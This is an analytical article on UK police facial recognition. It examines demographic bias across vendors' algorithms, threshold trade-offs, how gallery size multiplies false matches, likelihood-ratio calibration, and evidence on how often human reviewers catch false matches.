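The ratios are much less reliable than the rates. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% suggests that Black people had about 140 times as many false positives as white people. But the laboratory gives the white rate a standard error of 0.04%, equal to the rate itself, and the formula produces this result when all of a group's errors come from one person. The white figure probably reflects one woman, and perhaps one photograph of her. A second such case would have halved the ratio but barely changed the difference of 5.5 percentage points.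 The evidence for that difference is strong. The 95% interval for the rate among Black people runs from about 2.6% to 8.4%, and the laboratory calculates that so large an ethnic gap would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people who were in the gallery. It missed Black men most often, at 17%. At 0.8, the hit rates for the three ethnic groups were nearly equal, between 98.7% and 99.4%. Of the five thresholds in the report, 0.85 looks like the least bad compromise, with an overall hit rate of 97.4% and no significant differences in false positives.

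These rates describe the algorithm under equal conditions, which a real database doesn't provide. White men account for about 69% of arrests in the figures the laboratory cites, and Black women for 1%. If the roughly 19 million custody images in the Police National Database divide in about the same way, the database holds over 400 times as many images of white men as the test gallery did, and about six times as many of Black women. At the same threshold, false positives would rise for everyone, probably most for white men.

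The people the police search for also affect who comes up as a wrong candidate. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its probes to match arrests while keeping the balanced gallery. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men made up 27% of the wrong top candidates, compared with 7% of the arrests. Black women made up 9% of the wrong top candidates. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect who gets picked out more than the algorithm's bias does.

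### A threshold raised and lowered again

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results first reports that, at "the operational setting used by police", the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. It then says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell journalists which threshold the police use. But in the laboratory's table the hit rate falls to 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so a setting with a hit rate over 99% must be around 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

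Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on the council's documents, that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and that the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

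That is a very large drop, and it isn't clear how many of the lost candidates were true matches. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses only about 7 hits in 100. Either police probes are so much worse that true matches often score low, or many of the lost candidates were strangers, and quite possibly both are true. Counting the searches that return somebody can't separate the two explanations, but following up a sample of the lost candidates to see how their cases ended could.

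Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told the journalists that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Anyone overseeing a system from outside depends on somebody passing on the test results, and the data protection regulator was unhappy that this had not happened sooner. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

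Part of the problem was neglect. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when the current version was 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that the upgrades in between had significantly reduced bias. This is the vendor's own claim, but it would have been easy to test by running the newer version on the same photographs. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

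### Whether human checks contain the bias

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions, not the software. A trained operator reviews the candidate matches, an investigating officer reviews them again, and both must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office argues that these safeguards, which predate the test, reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. It has reissued the training and asked the police inspectorate to check what forces do in practice. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

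Human checks surely reduce the number of mistakes, but they may not narrow the relative gap between groups. Take the earlier example with 10 false positives in one group and 200 in the other, and suppose that reviewers reject 95% of wrong candidates in both groups. On average, 0.5 wrong candidates remain in the first group and 10 in the second, so the ratio is still 20. To narrow the gap, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups that the software confuses most. The National Physical Laboratory didn't test this, and its report puts the effect of human review outside its scope.

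The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Forces may not know that an arrest was wrongful, or that the software led to it, and the figure leaves out people whom police questioned and let go. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, agreed that no adverse effect on an individual case had come to light, but called this "more by luck than design". A case emerged in early 2026. Police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Any checks made in that case didn't stop the arrest, and the inspectorate later found investigators who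 didn't know that a result isn't evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and photographs, and it made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. Error rates therefore did not differ between groups, and the laboratory calls the algorithm equitable in that range.

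The results outside that range are more informative about the algorithm. The laboratory lowered the threshold until 2% of searches for absent people returned someone, a rate slightly below Cognitec's overall rate at a threshold of 0.8.

| | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

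The errors fall much more evenly, and the laboratory couldn't distinguish the remaining differences from chance. Black women still have the highest error rate of the six groups. At a very strict threshold they also have the highest miss rate, about 10%, compared with under 2% for Asian men. The algorithm is clearly better, but saying it has "no bias" would be an overstatement.

A test that made no errors on 60 Black women doesn't guarantee much about the next thousand. Even if 5% of Black women had a face that set off a false positive in such a test, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The laboratory also warns that image quality can shift the scores and make a different threshold necessary. Blurred CCTV might close the gap between 3,052 and 3,981. The Home Office said that operational tests would follow in early 2026, and those would be a better guide if they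 included enough people from each group.

### The Metropolitan Police's live system

Live systems had gone through this kind of test earlier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in its duty to consider how its live system might discriminate, as Computer Weekly recounts. The following year the Home Office funded the Metropolitan Police to test the NEC software that both forces used, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023) ran the evaluation. The same 401 volunteers each walked past live police cameras about ten times, among crowds of shoppers, over five days in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Police forces concluded from the results that a threshold of 0.6 or above gives fair false positive rates across groups.

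Critics say the sample was too small for that conclusion, and the arithmetic supports them. The volunteers made 3,988 passes in total. If one pass in 1,000 set off a false alert, the test would produce about four false alerts, too few to compare six groups. Repeat walks by the same person also add little information. The test could have revealed a very large gap at 0.6, but it couldn't rule out a smaller one.

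The National Physical Laboratory later ran the same footage through another company's software, which Essex Police uses, and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). To get more errors to study, the laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, at least ten times the size of a realistic one.

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers responsible | White FPIR | Asian FPIR | Black FPIR |
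|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.18% |

The differences are significant at 50 and below but not at 55, where the laboratory calls the algorithm equitable. Its averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts at 55, in ten walks, while a Black man and an Asian man caused one each. None of the three was white, but three volunteers picked at random would all be non-white about one time in five, so the result at 55 alone doesn't settle whether ethnicity matters. Given the differences at 50, the gap probably shrinks at 55 rather than disappearing, and 401 people are too few to reveal it.

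The laboratory's idea of "equitable" also includes a judgement about how much an error matters. It accepts a significant gap if the worst-off group still has fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes, a limit taken from national police guidance. At a threshold of 50, Black women would have about 2.7 false alerts per 1,000 passes with a watchlist of 18,000 and about 0.27 with a watchlist of 1,800, so only the shorter list meets the limit. This is defensible because fewer innocent people get stopped with the shorter list, but it means a force can fail the test by lengthening its watchlist, even if it keeps the same software and threshold.

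### Why Essex Police paused

Essex Police started using live face recognition in August 2024. An equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists test results the supplier provided during procurement. The force had also said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives fair. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software. Thresholds don't carry over from one product to another.

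The force then commissioned its own study from the University of Cambridge. The researchers sent 188 actors past cameras on working police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system found only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) gives the Black participants' difference as 27%. Essex stopped its deployments after the 77th, on 26 August 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) made this public the following March.

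The system works better on Black people, which is a less familiar sort of bias. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that offenders who walk past the cameras in Essex are more likely to be identified if they are Black. No innocent person suffers from that directly. But if Black and white people are wanted for the same offences, and the cameras pick out more of the Black ones, the police will arrest Black people more often only because of the software. One suggested cause is a training set with an unusually large number of Black faces.

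The laboratory's study of the same system, which reached Essex three months after the Cambridge one, found a difference in the same direction, with hit rates at 55 of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. The difference was not significant, so the study seemed to contradict Cambridge's. The studies differ mainly in the certainty of their results, and the laboratory's test was poorly suited to settling the question because it produced few misses to compare. Its hit rate was 89%, on sunny days, with volunteers who had agreed not to look down at their phones and watchlist portraits from the same day. The figures also don't separate the effect of ethnicity from those of weather and location, because more Black volunteers came on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the system did best for everyone.

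Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results at 50 and below. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time, and the Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Six errors are very few, but the disparity is in the same direction as in the laboratory's 48.

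Essex asked the supplier for improvements and took advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, and a local ethics committee. Taylor advised against a setting below 50 without an exceptional need, and against one above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. The committee told the force not to favour one study over the other. Essex chose 55 and said it was confident that the setting is fair.

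Part of that confidence comes from the force's records of earlier deployments, in which it found no disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. The force can't use those records to rebut the Cambridge finding, which concerns wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert. Essex also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't easily work out how many alerts to expect for each group.

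## Setting the threshold and predicting false alerts

Essex Police set the threshold for its live cameras at 55 rather than 50, accepting that it would find slightly fewer wanted people in return for fewer false alerts. The table shows the size of that trade-off. It applies the National Physical Laboratory's results for the force's Corsight software, with a watchlist of 18,000, to 50 people on the list and 100,000 who aren't.

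| Threshold | Wanted people found, out of 50 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 47 | 120 |
| 50 | 46 | 53 |
| 55 | 45 | 18 |
| 60 | 43 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 adds about 10 false alerts for each extra wanted person found. Going from 55 to 50 adds about 29 for each, and going from 50 to 45 adds about 65. If only 5 wanted people walked past, each extra find would bring ten times as many false alerts. The figures for the higher thresholds are rough because they are based on very few false alerts.

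### Who should decide

The police can't use a table like this alone to decide how many people they may stop by mistake to find one more person they want. That also depends on whether the watchlist holds murder suspects or shoplifters, and on what happens to someone after a false alert. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, leaves the decision to the senior officer responsible for the system. Its *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations, and warns forces against seeking a hit rate so high that they can't manage the false alerts.

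No law or formal policy requires a particular threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads work on live face recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, suggested that police could use a lower threshold in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. That might produce more false alerts. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's NEC software, it found no false positives at 0.64 and about one per 6,000 passers-by at 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, the software returned more false positives and wrongly matched Black people more often than others.

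A police force that wants a separate threshold for emergencies should choose it before an emergency occurs and name the people who can authorise its use. A named senior officer seems a better choice to authorise it than the vendor, which isn't accountable for the stops, or the operator, who may be under pressure to find someone quickly.

### How gallery size multiplies false matches

The false match rate (FMR) applies to a single comparison, so the chance that one comparison produces no false match is 1 − FMR. When a person who isn't on a watchlist of *N* images walks past, the software makes *N* such comparisons. If they are independent, the chance that none of them produces a false match is (1 − FMR)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is:

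FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

As long as *N* × FMR is much smaller than 1, the answer is very close to *N* × FMR.

With an FMR of one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000, the formula gives an FPIR of about 1%, or about 1,000 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by. This is ten times the College of Policing's suggested limit. Meeting the limit with this watchlist would require an FMR of one in ten million.

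With a gallery of 19 million, roughly the size of the Police National Database, the same FMR gives an average of 19 false matches per search. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery has about a one in 180 million chance of returning nobody. For only one such search in 100 to produce a false match, the FMR would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

The formula can also be used to estimate the FMR from the false alert rate. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software gave false alerts on about 0.18% of passes with a watchlist of 180,000, which implies an FMR of about one in 100 million. So an FMR of one in a million is a poor setting for live use, and modern software can achieve a much lower one.

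The comparisons in a real search aren't independent, because they all use the same probe. Suppose a gallery holds a million images and the FMR is one in a million. The formula gives a 63% chance that a search for an absent person will return somebody. But if one probe in ten is so blurred that it matches ten strangers on average, and the other nine match nobody, only about 10% of searches return anybody. Both cases average one false match per search, so the total is the same, but the formula overstates the share of searches that return a false match when those matches are concentrated in a few searches. Repeated photographs have a similar effect. The laboratory's 180,000 gallery images came from about 116,000 people, and a passer-by who resembles one photograph of a person will probably resemble the others.

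Using the wrong FMR can cause a larger error. An FMR measured on random pairs of people will be too low for relatives, or for a crowd and watchlist that are mostly young men. About 0.4% of births in the United States are identical twins, and the National Academies report that current algorithms can't tell them apart. A search for one twin will therefore almost always return the other if he is in the gallery. The formula doesn't apply to systems that adjust automatically as the gallery grows. For other systems it is good enough for a first estimate, but a force should choose its threshold from a measured FPIR.

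A longer watchlist requires a higher threshold to keep false alerts steady, and a higher threshold lowers the hit rate. With 18,000 images and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects one false alert per 1,900 people. Keeping roughly that rate with 180,000 images means raising the threshold to 60, which reduces the hit rate from 92% to 87%. If a force adds people it doesn't urgently want to find, it will therefore miss more of the people it urgently wants.

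### What share of alerts are correct

As with searches of stored images, the share of alerts that are correct depends partly on how many wanted people are there to find. Let *w* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *h* the hit rate and *f* the FPIR. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

share of alerts that are correct = *hw* ÷ [*hw* + *f*(1 − *w*)]

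The table applies this to the Corsight software at a threshold of 55, with a watchlist of 18,000.

| Wanted people per 100,000 passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 447 | 18 | 96% |
| 50 | 45 | 18 | 72% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 18 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | 5% |

Two recent London trials came out at opposite ends of this range. In one, the Metropolitan Police mounted fixed cameras in Croydon for six months, and more than 470,000 people walked past. There was one false alert, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and there were 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Even if the only correct alerts were those that led to the arrests, more than 99% of alerts were correct.

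The British Transport Police used software from the same vendor, NEC, at railway stations (Public Sector Executive, *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*). By June 2026, its cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). By September, the total had passed 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000. There had still been one false match, and no arrests had come directly from the system (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

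Both systems had excellent, almost identical false alert rates, but they differed in their correct alerts. Perhaps few wanted people travelled through those stations, or the watchlist was badly chosen, or the cameras missed people who were on it. Only a test with volunteers on the watchlist could rule out the last explanation.

### The Metropolitan Police's two percentages

The Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten, or about 0.5%, were false. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the number of faces scanned at more than three million, so the false alerts came to 0.0003% of faces scanned.

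Someone who isn't wanted has about a one in 300,000 (0.0003%) chance of setting off a false alert when they walk past the van. The 0.5% figure is relevant once an officer has received an alert, both to the officer and to the person flagged. About one alert in 200 was wrong, although with only ten mistakes to go on, the long-run figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%. Neither percentage covers the wanted people the cameras missed.

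The 0.5% also depends on how common wanted people were in the places where the force used the system. If they had been a hundred times rarer, the force would have had about 21 true alerts and still about 10 false ones. About a third of its alerts would have been wrong, while the published false alert rate would have stayed at 0.0003%. The College of Policing's limit of 0.1% is far looser than the rate the force achieved. At that limit, three million faces would produce 3,000 false alerts, compared with 2,067 true ones, so most alerts would be wrong.

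The force stopped six of the ten people, spoke to each of the six for under five minutes, and arrested none of the ten. Eight of the ten were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten people are too few to reliably measure a difference between ethnic groups, and a comparison would also need data on the ethnic make-up of the crowds and watchlists.

Ten false alerts is far fewer than the laboratory's test predicted. Its estimate of one per 6,000 people at a threshold of 0.6 would have meant about 500. POST gives 0.6 as the threshold for that year, but every deployment listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) used a minimum of 0.64. If the police had already moved to 0.64 that year, the change would explain much of the gap. Another possible explanation is the way police count alerts.

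The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls an alert "true" once somebody decides that the camera image and the watchlist image show the same person. It becomes a "confirmed true alert" only after an officer has spoken to the person and established who they are. An alert can therefore count as true even if the person leaves before an officer speaks to them. Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen this happen at London deployments.

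The 2026 record separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones. Between 6 January and 16 October, the cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts. The force lists 17 as false, or 0.6%, and 49 as true but unconfirmed. It lists none as false but unconfirmed, so it counted every unconfirmed alert as a success. If all 49 were mistakes, the share of wrong alerts would be 2.3%, which is nearly four times as high but still a good record. A few rows are also incomplete. For example, seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September appear in none of the four columns.

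Small deployments provide much less evidence about the false alert rate. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* covers a deployment at the port of Holyhead, where cameras scanned about 10,000 faces and the system raised no incorrect alerts. The record lists the incorrect alert rate as 0, but a system that wrongly flagged one person in 3,400 would have a 5% chance of producing the same result.

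### A threshold or a list of fixed length

A live camera needs a threshold, because nobody can look through a list of candidates for every passer-by. For a retrospective search, the software generally lets the police limit the number of candidates returned, set a minimum score, or do both (National Physical Laboratory, 2025).

The best argument for a fixed-length list is that it keeps true matches that score low because the image is poor. British police chiefs gave up a stricter threshold on the Police National Database because they feared losing such leads. A list also makes the work per search predictable, but the total can be very large. If British forces looked at 20 candidates for each of the roughly 25,000 searches they run a month, they would have half a million faces to compare, nearly all belonging to people other than the one sought.

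A threshold lets the software return no match, which is often the right answer. It also leaves fewer strangers for the reviewer to accept by mistake and gives the auditor a false positive rate to measure and predict. But a reviewer who sees mostly correct matches may stop looking hard for wrong ones.

As a gallery grows, more strangers clear a fixed threshold, and the user can see the list getting longer. With a fixed-length list, the number of candidates stays the same, but the strangers on it look more like the probe. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research on the effect of gallery size. Pangelinan and colleagues found that adding people to a gallery raised the scores of the best-matching strangers, while the scores of true matches barely moved. Vareto and colleagues tested galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that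 each doubling in size lowered the share of searches that ranked the right person first by about the same amount. A reviewer who learned the job on a small local gallery will see much closer lookalikes in a national one, even though the list is the same length.

A sensible compromise for investigations would be to apply a threshold and a short maximum list length by default. For a serious crime with a poor image, an investigator could ask for a longer list, provided the system marked the candidates below the threshold and recorded the request. The National Academies note that policy usually fixes the length of the list, but that some agencies already let investigators change it for serious crimes.

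### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

A threshold treats a score that only just clears it in the same way as one far above it. Courts increasingly want to know how strong the evidence is, and one way to express this is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the images show one person ÷ probability of this score if they show two people

Suppose 2% of mated pairs score close to 0.7, but only 0.002% of non-mated pairs do. A score of 0.7 then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. This doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the two images show the same person, because the odds also depend on the other evidence:

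odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence leaves 10,001 people who are equally likely to be the man on the CCTV, the odds for any one of them are 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance. If the other evidence had already narrowed the field to 11 people, the odds would start at 1 to 10, and the same ratio would raise them to 100 to 1, or about a 99% chance.

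This matters most when the suspect came from a search. Even with perfect calibration, a gallery of a million strangers could contain as many as 1,000 people with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more, and a search is designed to find them.

To convert scores into likelihood ratios, an analyst runs the software on many pairs of known identity and fits a curve to the results, usually by logistic regression. The curve estimates the odds that a pair with a given score is mated. Those odds depend on the mix of pairs in the data, so the analyst divides them by the overall odds. If the data contain 1,000 mated and 100,000 non-mated pairs, the overall odds are 1 to 100, and a score with fitted odds of 10 to 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The analyst then checks the curve on people who weren't in the original data, and caps the likelihood ratio where there are too few pairs to estimate it, since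 a few thousand non-mated pairs can't support a ratio of a million.

The pairs also have to resemble the case. To assess a match between a CCTV still and a custody photograph, the analyst needs pairs that combine those two kinds of image and show people of known identity from a suitable population. Such collections hardly exist, according to *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), by a scientist at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. One of the few, SCface, contains images of 130 people, most of them Croatian.

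Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people instead, made simulated CCTV stills of them, and used the stills to calibrate a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. On the real surveillance images in SCface, this calibration worked almost as well as one made from SCface itself. About 0.5% of pairs got a likelihood ratio that supported the wrong conclusion. But this worked only with one adjustment to the scores, which Geradts picked after trying several. Another adjustment gave 4–7% of non-mated pairs a ratio above 1, which would count as evidence against an innocent person. The method needs testing on other real CCTV before anyone relies on it in court.

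Poor images affect likelihood ratios in two ways. First, they make the scores of true matches more like those of strangers, so a correct ratio moves closer to 1. With the threshold set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons, the commercial system missed 17% of true matches on simulated CCTV stills and 44% on simulated video. Second, a calibration made from clear photographs gives wrong ratios for blurred ones. For example, if clear pictures of the same person rarely score as low as 0.5, the calibration will treat 0.5 as evidence of two different people, even though it may be an ordinary score for a blurred true match. Very poor images also sometimes score high against strangers, which the calibration can mistake for evidence of a match.

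Adding a measure of image quality to the calibration helped considerably in Geradts's tests on video. But a laboratory can leave out difficult images without noticing. On its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. Skipping those images would make the validation results look better than they should and leave the system untested on the pictures that cause the most trouble in practice.

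Calibration doesn't remove differences between groups either. A single calibration for everybody overstated the strength of the evidence for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces on CCTV and video, by a factor of about two for the worst-affected groups, and understated it for European faces. The same problem appeared for Indian and white faces in two collections of real faces, though its size varied a good deal. Calibrating each group separately didn't improve overall accuracy, and it would require the laboratory to establish the suspect's group. Geradts recommends that laboratories report results for each group and type of image, so a court can see how the method performs on people and pictures like those in the case.

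## Checking a match by eye

Whatever threshold a police force sets, some false matches will score above it, and the force relies on people to notice them. People are much worse at comparing the faces of strangers than those of friends and family. Most still expect to be good at comparing faces, because they recognise people they know without effort.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People comparing two photographs of a stranger have to guess whether a difference comes from the person or from the camera, because they haven't seen the face in many lights, moods and haircuts, as someone who knows it has. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which people looked for a young man's face among ten sharp portraits. They got 30% of the answers wrong, even though the two photographs of each man were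 taken only minutes apart.

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people much better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with the photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else. They did no better than students at matching one photograph to another. Some officers were very accurate, but they weren't the longest-serving.

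Police work makes matches harder to check because custody photographs may be years old, and people make considerably more mistakes when more than a year separates two pictures. Wrong matches can also be rare, which makes them easier to miss. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. False alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras have been much rarer than one in ten.

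A search of a million photographs returns the few that most resemble the probe, so the reviewer has to reject closer lookalikes than anyone would meet by chance. Reviewers easily catch errors that look absurd. The psychologist Rob Jenkins gave Canadian MPs this as a reason to keep human review, but he also warned that reviewers with the final say would add mistakes of their own (openparliament.ca, 2022).

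### How many false matches reviewers catch

The best evidence on whether ordinary people can catch current software's mistakes comes from an experiment sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, took sharp, passport-style photographs of about 2,090 people and compared them using four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. Between these thresholds lie three bands of false matches. A pair in the loosest band passes the one-in-1,000 threshold but fails the one-in-10,000 threshold.

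For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band. They added the three same-person pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. They then asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". The volunteers had no time limit and didn't know what the algorithm had decided.

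The people checking matches by eye accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. They recognised only 67% of the true pairs. The table applies these results to a million comparisons between strangers. The middle band's acceptance rate is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Band of FMR | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches that survive review |
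|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | about 77 |
| One in 10,000 to one in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | about 9 |
| One in 100,000 to one in a million | 9 | 21% | about 2 |

At the loosest threshold, a system would let through all three bands, and about 88 of those 999 false matches would survive review. At a threshold of one in 100,000, only the 9 in the last band would get through, and about 2 would survive. At either setting, about one higher-scoring pair would also get through, but the study didn't test such pairs. Loosening the threshold would therefore leave many more false matches after review, even though reviewers would catch a larger share of them because they are easier to spot.

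The paper's discussion states that detection "dropped by more than half" at the highest setting, but in its data reviewers caught 91.5% of false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, a fall of about a seventh. The sentence was presumably meant to report the share they missed, which more than doubled.

Reviewers would probably reject fewer true matches in practice than the 67% figure for true pairs suggests. The study used only six different true pairs, all picked because the software found them difficult, and counted "not sure" as "different". Each volunteer also saw three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have made "different" seem the safer answer. But the algorithms missed at most 1% of true pairs at any of the thresholds, so on good photographs a force may still lose more true matches to its reviewers than to a strict threshold.

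Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others. These figures are calculated from the study's published measures of sensitivity and bias.

| Algorithm | False matches accepted, loosest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, as well as how many it makes. This is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four algorithms is thin. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's pairs, but each percentage in the table rests on only three pairs. If two of algorithm C's pairs in the strictest band fooled 15% of reviewers and the third fooled 57%, the average would be 29%, and one unlucky resemblance would explain the whole gap. The rise from the loosest band to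 the strictest is much more believable because it appears with all four.

Police reviewers will often face harder pairs than the study's. Its strictest band stops at an FMR of one in a million, which is far too loose for a gallery the size of the Police National Database. A stranger who got past a threshold strict enough for that gallery would resemble the probe more closely than the faces in almost any of the study's pairs resemble each other. CCTV stills are also worse than passport-style portraits. But police operators have some training, and the study took the hardest pairs in each band, so its acceptance rates are higher than they would be for the band as a whole.

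### Choosing from a list

Reviewers do worse with a retrospective search, which gives them several candidates at once. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with real Australian passport photographs and an early version of the Cognitec software that British police later used. For each probe, the software searched more than a million passports and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with an older picture of the person in the probe. For adults, this picture was taken nearly ten years earlier. Participants had to pick the right face or say that it wasn't there.

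Thirty-six students with no time limit were right on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. A second experiment gave people 18 seconds per list and compared three groups.

| Group | People | Lists correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

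Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day. The staff did better than random guessing among the nine possible answers, which would give about 11%, but they chose the wrong person often enough to cancel out the benefit of looking. Years in the job made no difference, and individual scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%.

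The study suggests halving a vendor's benchmark score to estimate how well the software and its users perform together. This is too rough to rely on, because the 48% figure combines lists with and without the right person, and a real workload has a different mix. In searches for passport fraud, for example, the right person would usually be on far fewer of the lists. Still, the benchmark score doesn't account for reviewers' errors. If the software ranks the right man third and the reviewer picks the man ranked first, the search has failed.

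Longer lists make reviewers less accurate. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson tested the effect of list length in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (2018), and *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites their result as a reason to expect more mistakes from systems that return dozens or hundreds of faces. Better software may not solve this, because newer algorithms can make the reviewer's job harder (Clothier and colleagues, 2024, as reported by Edakoth and colleagues). A better algorithm is more likely to include the right person, but the strangers it returns also look more like the probe.

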